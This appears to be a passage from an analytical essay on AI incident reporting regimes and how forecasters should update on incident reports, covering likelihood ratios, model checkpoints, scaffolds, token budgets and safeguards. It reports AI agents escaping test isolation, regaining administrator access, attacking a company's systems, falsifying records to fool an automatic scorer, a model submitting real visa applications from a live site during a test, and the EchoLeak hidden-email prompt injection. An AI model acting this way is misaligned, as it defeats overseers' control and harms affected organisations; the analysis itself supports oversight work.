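The AI Incident Database is public and relies on news reports and reader submissions. It broadly defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Editors can classify an incident in several ways. One classification covers the system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, and the editor marks each label as "known" or "potential". Another includes whether a human or an AI caused the harm. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that nobody had applied any of these classifications to the whole database.

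The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025. Reporters describe how the system was being used, who suffered harm, and whether the AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor. They also report the system's autonomy and whether several AI systems interacted, both of which would have been useful in July. However, the OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm has happened, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, would include near misses and require companies to report them.

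News reports are a poor source of the technical details that forecasters need. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list three types of information that public databases generally lack:

- Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the agent, including its instructions, its written reasoning and the results of its actions.
- System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and the software around it, the settings, and any recent changes.
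- Tool information covers which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do and how it got access to them.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company should report and what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report would include redacted logs, exact versions and basic facts about the tools. The company would keep the complete logs, the change history, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. Companies need to decide early what to keep because they delete data. When the paper appeared, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. With a 30-day limit, OpenAI would have lost its May logs of the first message boards before it discovered the July attack.

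EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's assistant Copilot, shows why the logs matter. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices why the assistant complied. It may have lacked the capability to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, which would be a matter of propensity. A forecaster would expect a more capable model to solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

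This scheme describes the system more thoroughly than the others do, but it explains incidents as errors. It divides causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (its task, tools and information) and cognitive errors (failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly). The July agents' attack would count as a bad decision. That label is reasonable for preventing another attack, but the scheme has no category for how skilfully the agents carried it out.

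Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, which deals best with information that arrives slowly. Each report is marked initial, follow-up or final, and a shared ID number links reports in the same series. The first report needs only what a reporter can reasonably know early on, such as the system, the type of harm and the suspected causes. The reporter describes what the system did and its possible causes in separate fields. The reporter also marks each date, the number of people affected and the economic damage as "known", "estimated" or "unknown".

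With linked reports, anyone who found OpenAI's July 21 statement about a "pre-release model" could also have found the correction a week later. But the template's tick boxes for certainty would not have warned readers that the description might be wrong, because there are none beside the model's name and version, even though Sidhu and colleagues want reporters to mark how certain they are of every answer.

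Autonomy gets even less space. It appears only as an example of what a reporter might mention in an optional text box about the system's setup. Without a scale, one company might call an agent "supervised" because a person could have stopped it, while another might use the word only if a person approved every step.

Designers of any new form also have to consider whether it will stay useful as AI changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on AI technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A capability field would likewise stop distinguishing between new models if its highest grade were a benchmark that they all pass.

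### What the law requires

AI laws tend to set a high threshold for what companies must report. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents", defined as those that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition leaves out near misses. Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in medicine and hiring.

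Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. Those that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to meeting this duty by identifying the model, reconstructing the chain of events and analysing the root causes. They also report related patterns from their monitoring, which can include data on near misses. They update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Ezell and colleagues examined the Code's third draft and objected that the EU had not explained how to do a root cause analysis or what information to base it on.

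California's law, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four kinds of event. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control of a model, which count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version of the New York act would have tied incidents to thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

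The two state laws require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short, plain description. California also requires developers to state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. A developer could comply with either law without reporting the number of agents, their instructions, or what people did.

| Law or code | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
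|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | National authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
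| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The state |

None of these rules requires a company to publish its report. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year. Forecasters could learn from it how many incidents companies reported, but probably not what any particular model did.

California's definition may not cover the July incident. No one is known to have been hurt, so the clause about deception is the most likely to apply. The agents did falsify records, but since their target was an automatic scorer, OpenAI could argue that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Cotra would presumably disagree. None of the six main public accounts was a legal filing. Forecasters know as much as they do about the incident because the companies chose to publish and OpenAI gave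 outsiders access.

### What the forms leave empty

A forecaster needs to know five basic things: which system ran, how autonomously it worked, how new the achievement was, how many attempts there were, and how confident the writer is in each answer. In the table, "empty" means that a scheme has no field for that item, although a careful writer might still mention it.

| Scheme | System | Autonomy | Novelty | Attempts | Confidence |
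|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's template | Empty | Partly: timeline of who did what | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| VERIS | Empty for the attacker's AI | Partly: type of actor | Empty | Empty | Partly: "unknown" allowed |
| AI Incident Database | Partly: type of technology | Partly: human or AI cause | Empty | Empty | Partly: causes "known" or "potential" |
| OECD framework | Partly: use and interacting systems | Yes | Empty | Empty | Empty |
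| Ezell and colleagues | Yes: versions, settings, scaffold and tools | Partly: readers can work it out from logs | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Yes: model name and version | Partly: optional text | Empty | Empty | Partly: dates and amounts |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes: model involved | Partly: chain of events | Empty | Partly: near misses | Empty |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

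None of the templates or schemes in the table records whether an incident was novel. Novelty hardly matters for prevention, because a weakness has to be fixed whether an agent was the first to exploit it or the thousandth. Verizon had to compare its cases with a separate collection of known malware to find out how unusual they were.

The attempts column is nearly as empty, and this gap is harder to fix because all these schemes start a record only when something goes wrong. Runs in which nothing went wrong are never recorded. Near-miss reports help, but they also cover only runs in which something happened. None of the schemes in the table has a field for a count like the 533 agents already on the message board when the July attack began.

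## How much one report should move a forecast

How far a report should move a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the report if AI systems have the capability in question divided by the chance of seeing it if they do not.

Suppose the family with the missing roast now has a puppy and a cat instead of the dog. The cat can reach the kitchen counter. The family doubts that the puppy can, and puts the odds at 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. Then they come home to an empty plate. They reckon this would happen on 60% of afternoons if both animals can reach the counter, and on 10% if only the cat can. The likelihood ratio is six, so the odds become 6 to 3, a probability of about 67%. In general,

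posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those before the evidence and the posterior odds are those after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast where it was, however much damage the incident did. If the cat cleared the plate every afternoon, the empty plate would be no evidence at all about the puppy.

### The five steps to a public report

Before the public reads about a successful attack or escape, an agent must have had an opportunity, made an attempt and succeeded, and then somebody must have detected it and disclosed it. The chance that a run leads to such a report is therefore

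P(report) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt) × P(detection | success) × P(disclosure | detection)

where the vertical bar means "given". In the earlier example of an agent with 10,000 chances to get around a restriction, the expected number of successes was ten. If the company detects half of them and discloses a fifth of what it detects, the public hears of one. Doubling any of the five chances would double the expected number of reports, but only the third, success given an attempt, is capability.

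Harmful incidents can increase even as AI systems improve, if the number of opportunities for harm grows fast enough. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States sought support. This happened in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which people sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. Meanwhile, matching cases in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to at least 10,014, almost entirely because two of the new entries each covered many cases.

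Companies find more incidents when they start looking for them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the July incident, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Search effort also affects companies' routine statistics. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cautions that Anthropic's counts of banned accounts partly reflect how much the company invests in finding misuse.

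Disclosure has depended largely on companies' choices. California officials said the July incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). In October, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. With more searching for incidents and more pressure to disclose them, the number of reports would probably have risen that autumn even if agents had stopped improving in July.

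*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Agents could already fill in web forms, so the case is mainly evidence that the model could reach the live site during a test and would use it.

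Anthropic disclosed this in October, months after the event. Delays like this are common. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon would nearly triple between the event and the report if incidents involving agents took that long to become public. Forecasters should therefore date the evidence from the event.

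The five factors also determine the likelihood ratio. If two hypotheses about an agent differ only in its chance of success, the other four cancel out. But a more capable agent may also be better at hiding what it did. If a company would detect half of a weaker agent's successes and only a quarter of a stronger agent's, the likelihood ratio is half what the success rates alone would give.

### One success on a 100-hour task

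Suppose a company reports that an agent completed, without human help, a job that would take a skilled person 100 hours. This example treats that figure as exact, though in a real incident it would be a rough estimate. The company does not name the model, and a forecaster wants to know whether its time horizon was 5 hours or 27. By METR's measurements, the best public models had time horizons of about 5 hours in January 2026 and up to 27 hours in November.

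The simplest version of METR's success curve, with β equal to 1, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

For a 100-hour task, this gives a success probability of 1/(1 + 100/27), or about 21%, if the horizon is 27 hours, and 1/(1 + 100/5), or about 5%, if it is 5 hours. One success in one attempt therefore favours the longer horizon by about 4.5 to 1. A forecaster who had given the longer horizon a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should now give it about 53%.

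Now suppose the company had set agents to work on 100 different jobs of this length and would have published the same report if any attempt had succeeded. The forecaster then knows only that at least one attempt succeeded. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, 27-hour horizon | Same, 5-hour horizon | Likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
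|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 5% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% | 2.4 | 37% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 77% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99.2% | 1.01 | 20% |

With 100 attempts, even the weaker agent would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so the report provides almost no evidence about the horizon.

A count of the failures would make the report informative again, but it could then favour the shorter horizon instead. One success and nine failures would favour it slightly, by about 1.2 to 1. One success and 99 failures would favour it by more than 30 million to 1, because an agent with the longer horizon should have succeeded about 21 times in 100 attempts.

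### If the attempts are not independent

A ratio of 30 million to 1 is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is reasonable if the 100 jobs have little in common, but not if the agent tried one job 100 times, because an agent that fails a job once will often fail it again. In METR's data, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this would happen in only about 60% of cases if the runs were independent.

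In the extreme case, an agent either always or never completes a given job. The other 99 attempts then provide no evidence beyond the first, and the likelihood ratio stays at 4.5.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a less extreme case. Among jobs of the same length, the agent's risk of failure may be constant throughout each job but higher in the more difficult ones. Averaging over many such jobs can produce exactly the success curve used above. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at one job is then about 74% with the longer horizon and 23% with the shorter, a ratio of about 3.3.

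On the same assumption, one success and 99 failures at a single job would favour the *longer* horizon by about 1.8 to 1. The failures show that the job is very hard for this agent, but an agent with a 5-hour horizon would not complete most 100-hour jobs even once in 100 attempts. The same totals can therefore favour either horizon, depending on whether the agent tried one job 100 times or 100 jobs once each.

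### If the curve has a different shape

The other assumption is the shape of the success curve. When METR (2026) examined its methods in March, none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, so its data barely constrained the curve beyond that point. Using other reasonable curve shapes changed the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model, by a factor of only about 1.5. At 100 hours, the estimates can differ much more.

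In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest alternative, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance on one day's work has a 25% chance on two days' work. An agent with a 5-hour horizon would have about a one-in-a-million chance on a 100-hour task, and a single success would be overwhelming evidence for the longer horizon.

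Ord has since changed his mind. Gus Hamilton refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change as a task goes on, and found that the risk appeared to fall for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts this result and notes that the Weibull and METR's curve fit the data about equally well. (Zhao objects that the apparent fall could come from mixing easy and hard tasks. That matters for explaining how agents fail, but it does not change the average success rates used here.)

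METR's curve is also usually a little shallower than the example's. Each doubling of a task's length doubles the odds of failure in the example, but multiplies them by about 1.8 at the average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

| Assumed curve | Chance of success, 27-hour horizon | Same, 5-hour horizon | Ratio for one success in one attempt | Ratio for at least one in 100 independent attempts |
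|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve in the example | 21% | 5% | 4.5 | 1.01 |
| METR's average slope | 24% | 7% | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| Weibull, with a typical slope for AI agents | 22% | 1.5% | 14 | 1.3 |
| Constant risk of failure | 8% | 0.0001% | About 80,000 | About 10,000 |

Excluding the curve that Ord has abandoned, a single success favours the longer horizon by between 3.5 and 14 to 1. That range is too wide to justify a precise figure, but a success supports the longer horizon under every curve, and supports it much less if there were 100 independent attempts. A forecaster whose answer depends heavily on the curve should try several and report the range.

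### What one success proves

A single success proves that the achievement was possible under the conditions in which it happened, no matter how many other attempts fail. One well-documented case is therefore enough to answer some forecasting questions, such as "Will any AI agent complete a 100-hour job without human help by the end of the year?"

Whether the best public model will complete at least half of such jobs is a very different question. In the worked example, the probability of success is well below 50% under either horizon, so the success would be unusual under both hypotheses. To estimate reliability, a forecaster needs a count of successes and failures, with a confidence interval around the observed success rate. An account of one run is also a poor guide to typical performance, because people choose to write about the memorable ones.

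An incident's conditions matter as much to a forecast as what the AI achieved. The July attack showed that a large group of agents, with reduced refusals and in some cases very large budgets, could break into a real company's systems without human direction. This doesn't establish that one agent could do it, or that a customer could get the same result from a product with its safeguards on.

One success also cannot establish a trend. It shows that the capability existed by that date, but the capability may have arrived earlier, because an earlier model might also have succeeded if anyone had tried it on the same task. A forecaster who assumes the capability arrived when it was first reported will tend to see sudden jumps where progress was gradual.

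Rare successes can still matter. If an attack works once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Forecasters should take that chance seriously when estimating harm, but account for the agent's 99.99% failure rate when estimating its reliability.

### The surprise test

Before working out a likelihood ratio, a forecaster can do a quicker check of how likely the event seemed beforehand. If the forecast already gave it a high probability, the event should not move the forecast far. No hypothesis can make an event more than 100% likely, so when the event happens, a hypothesis's probability can grow by at most a factor of one divided by the event's prior probability.

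Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some company will report an agent escaping from a test environment this year. If one does, the forecaster's probability for any hypothesis can grow by a factor of at most 1.25, so a 20% belief that agents have reached some new level of skill can rise only to 25%. If the forecaster had given such a report a 5% chance, the limit would be a factor of 20. An expected event that fails to happen can also be informative, but a missing report is weaker evidence, since the event may have happened without anyone detecting or disclosing it.

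The test works only if the forecaster wrote the probability down in advance, because almost anything seems predictable once it has happened. It also works better on the important details than on the headline. A forecaster might have expected an escape in July, but Cotra, at least, did not expect hundreds of separately launched agents to cooperate. Cotra's list of mistakes is in effect a surprise test done afterwards.

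A report must be surprising to justify a large update, but surprise alone is not enough. The exact number of messages the agents sent in July was very improbable beforehand, whether or not agents had become more capable. A strange accident, such as an unusual combination of faulty settings, may be equally unlikely under both hypotheses, which would make the likelihood ratio 1.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Each of the six accounts of the July incident should have moved a forecast only as far as its new information justified. Evidence from separate incidents can overlap too. If each of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September had a likelihood ratio of 4.5, multiplying the ratios would give more than 8,000 to 1, but that would be valid only if the incidents were independent given each hypothesis. Incidents that involved the same model or the same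 flawed test would together be much weaker evidence.

### Are incidents too selected to use?

One objection to applying this arithmetic to incidents is that reported incidents are not a random sample. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database is neither complete nor representative. News coverage favours surprising or controversial events, and the database draws almost exclusively on English-language reports. The paper adds that such collections typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

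This objection is largely right for raw counts. Self-driving cars provide a rare check on them, because California records the miles the cars drive and requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They concluded that statistical models built on such databases are not enough to determine risk, though experts who know the field can use them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when a forecaster compares two periods. But the biases were not stable in the autumn of 2026, when companies were searching harder and facing new demands to disclose. Deliberate misuse is even harder to count, since attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams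 with their own method.

The objection is much weaker against a single, well-documented success. Selection affects which successes people hear about, but it cannot turn a failure into a success. A forecaster can also calculate how selection affects the likelihood ratio, as in the case of the 100 attempts, where the company would have published whichever success it found.

A forecaster can still calculate an update when the number of attempts is unknown. Suppose the forecaster thinks it equally likely that the company made one attempt or 100 independent ones. The chance of at least one success is then about 61% with the 27-hour horizon and 52% with the 5-hour horizon, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. This is much closer to the ratio for 100 attempts (1.01) than to the ratio for one (4.5), because a company that made 100 attempts is far more likely to have had a success to report. If the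 company then confirms that the agent made only one attempt, the ratio becomes 4.5, and the forecaster's probability for the 27-hour horizon rises from 20% to 53% instead of to 23%.

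## Describe the system: model, scaffold, safeguards and budget

In the 100-hour job example, the forecaster had to guess between two time horizons because the company had not named the model. With a name, the forecaster could have looked up the horizon. An incident report should describe the system that ran in enough detail for readers to find or estimate its results on ordinary tests. A name alone is not enough, because the same model can achieve much more or much less with a different budget or with its safeguards switched off.

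### The model

One model name can cover several checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in training. Anthropic gave two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to get all the way through both of AISI's simulated networks. A forecaster who knew only the name could credit the older checkpoint with this result and date the capability too early.

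The report should also state who can use the model and what the company itself uses it for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls a model "unreleased" if almost nobody outside the company has access, and "internally deployed" if it does privileged work such as AI research, even if the public can also use it. Forecasters need to know whether a model is unreleased to judge what criminals can do, and what work it does inside the company to judge how much AI research is automated. OpenAI's prototype was unreleased, and OpenAI reports that only a small number of its staff used it, for research.

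A retrospective should give both the date the model's training ended and the date of the incident. Without the training date, a forecaster will tend to date the capability to the incident, which may be months too late. The training date also helps establish whether a published solution to the task could have been in the training data.

A company can easily leave out special training because it sees that training as just part of how the model was made. OpenAI did mention that it trained the prototype in persistence and teamwork, "among other capabilities". Without this information, a forecaster might expect any model of similar size to behave as the prototype did. But OpenAI did not report how much of this training the prototype had, and it removed some context about the prototype's training and use from the report by Wijk and colleagues.

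A model's family can be informative too. The model that regained administrator access on July 19 came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, so its basic skills may have been close to Astra's. But it had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, so it may have behaved quite differently.

### How far ahead of the public the model was

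Most public benchmark results are for models that outsiders can use, so an incident with an unreleased model can reveal a new capability before any public benchmark does. This makes such incidents valuable but hard to place on a timeline.

If the longest time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a company's internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, the internal model's horizon is about 1.8 times as long. A forecaster who thinks the internal model is public will overestimate the time horizon available to customers and attackers by that factor.

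The forecaster may also misjudge the speed of progress. If they compare a public model from January with this internal model from July, they will attribute nine months of progress to a six-month period, and a doubling time of 3.6 months will appear to be 2.4. To avoid this, forecasters should keep internal and public models on separate trend lines, but they can do so only if the report identifies which kind of model was involved.

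There is little evidence about how large the gap usually is. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR found that none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19, according to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The internal models could still have been two or three months ahead, because the comparison includes models documented as late as mid-May. A company can also document a model publicly without releasing it.

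A company can state the gap without revealing how it built the model. Epoch AI reports a similar gap for open-weight models, which since January 2026 have been on average 8 points behind the best closed models on its capabilities index. It equates this to four months, and says 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The best comparison would therefore use a test that resembles the work in the incident.

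OpenAI's description of the prototype includes no such comparison. OpenAI calls it "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol", but models of the same size can differ greatly in skill. Forecasters still cannot tell whether the prototype in July was one month ahead of publicly available models, six months ahead, or ahead only in persistence.

### Scaffold, tools and instructions

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Readers who don't know that the scaffold changed could easily mistake this 9.5-point gap for the improvement from a new generation of model.

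However, most such comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, and scores also vary by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 percentage points. The test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and chance alone accounted for about two.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent), then repeated runs with nothing changed to measure the effect of chance. On the 45 hardest tasks of another programming benchmark, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was best for all the models.

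There were exceptions. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, apparently in part because it did not prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With a different model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A forecaster who does not know about such a scaffold fault will mistake it for a limit of the model.

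The scaffold also affects how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model reads and writes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

For programming tasks of ordinary length, a forecaster who does not know the scaffold will usually be wrong by only a few points, but that may not hold for other work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing research but only 0.15 on one about using websites, though the second figure is very uncertain. Runs that last for days probably also depend more on how the scaffold manages the model's memory.

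The scaffold can matter far more for propensity than for capability. OpenAI found that a product's scaffold and standing instructions can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which is a much larger effect than any of those on skill. But its technical report names ChatGPT's scaffold in one passage and the scaffold of Codex, its programming agent, in another, for what seems to be the same experiment. OpenAI also changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so readers cannot tell which of them made the difference.

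An agent's tools and network access determine which shortcuts it can take. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off internet access. If they had kept the runs and not reported the web access, readers would have credited the models with repairs the models had only looked up.

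The exact wording of the task shows how much help the agent had and whether anyone asked it to do what it did. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the official fix. A success therefore shows that the agent can use a known flaw, not that it can find one. In July, the agents also found flaws nobody had pointed out, which is a different skill. Readers can separate the two skills only because they know what the task provided.

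### Tokens, time and cost

The budget limits how long an agent can keep trying. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect by running the same models with different token limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models completed cybersecurity tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million, they achieved the same success rate on tasks about 14 hours long.

The budget even changes how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recounts. AISI had based the 4.7-month figure on the smaller budget. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger one. (A trend 60% steeper than a 4.7-month doubling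 would double about every 2.9 months.)

Extra tokens do not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. All six used the same simple scaffold, and each had ten runs at every task. In half of the runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
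|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains in programming were small partly because the budgets were already large. In separate tests on 71 cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

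Feedback also affects how much retries help. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying added 25 points when the model learned whether its answer was right, and 9 points without that information. Hacking a real system often provides this kind of feedback, since the model can see, for example, whether a stolen password works.

Omitting the token budget from a retrospective can therefore lead forecasters to underestimate or overestimate what an agent can do. If the agent failed with 2 million tokens, a forecaster may wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill. If it succeeded with a billion, the forecaster may expect a customer who can afford only a fraction of that to get the same result.

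The number of tokens used can also expose errors in an account of the incident. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and that token use grows almost in proportion to the length of the task. A 100-hour task should then take at least tens of millions. If an agent reportedly finished one with a million, it probably found a shortcut or had help, although individual tasks vary a lot.

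Reporting the budget in money helps forecasters estimate who else could do the same thing, and when. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular. The reported cost must also include failed runs. In Wang and colleagues' results, a successful run by GPT-5.4 cost about $12, but the model solved only 54 of 898 tasks, at an average of $25 per task attempted, so each success cost about $420 once failures are counted.

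Wang and colleagues report most of what a forecaster needs. For each model, they give the scaffold, the two-hour time limit, the number of tasks solved, the average running time and the number of calls to the model. They also give the cost for most models. These details help explain why Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The newer model stopped after 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 for the older one, so it may have declined the work or given up early. If so, its score would be a poor measure of its skill.

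The best public result in that paper was 157 tasks, by Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI said that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, which implies that at least one of them had solved each of the other 700. A forecaster can't tell how much of the difference between these figures, which are only months apart, is progress. OpenAI's figure combines many attempts by several models, some with far larger budgets, and its scorer did not check whether the models had used the intended flaw.

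OpenAI did not report how far the largest budgets in the July incident exceeded those in its products. Wijk and colleagues found that most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and that many agents ran for days, but OpenAI had them remove the exact budgets. A forecaster therefore cannot estimate what the attack cost, or when someone else could afford to repeat it.

### When the safeguards are off

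The July agents ran without three protections that OpenAI uses in its products: classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out.

This makes the incident weaker evidence about products, where the agents would have had to get past all of these safeguards. OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the July transcripts and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That is encouraging, though a replay cannot show what the agents would have tried next if blocked.

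The missing safeguards also make the incident stronger evidence about capability. An agent running with safeguards may fail because a filter stopped it, and that failure reveals little about its skill. Without safeguards, how far it gets depends much more on what it can do. But the incident doesn't show how often an agent would do the same in normal use with safeguards on.

Which of these matters more depends on the forecast. For "Will a customer's agent break into another company this year?", a forecaster should discount the July incident heavily. For "Will criminals have agents that can do this?", the discount should be much smaller, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If open-weight models stay 6 to 7 months behind the best public closed models in cybersecurity, they would match those of July 2026 in January or February 2027. Matching the prototype could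 take longer, depending on how far ahead of those public models it was.

"Safeguards off" is too vague for an incident report, because some protections are usually still on. Neither of the July models was "helpful-only" (trained to help with any request), and some agents refused to take part. The network isolation was also on, and the agents broke through it. A forecaster who read only that the safeguards were off might assume that nothing had blocked the agents and so underestimate their skill.

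### A minimum entry and a full entry

The minimum entry should fit in a short paragraph that an engineer can write on the first day, with "unknown" where necessary. For the July incident, it could have read:

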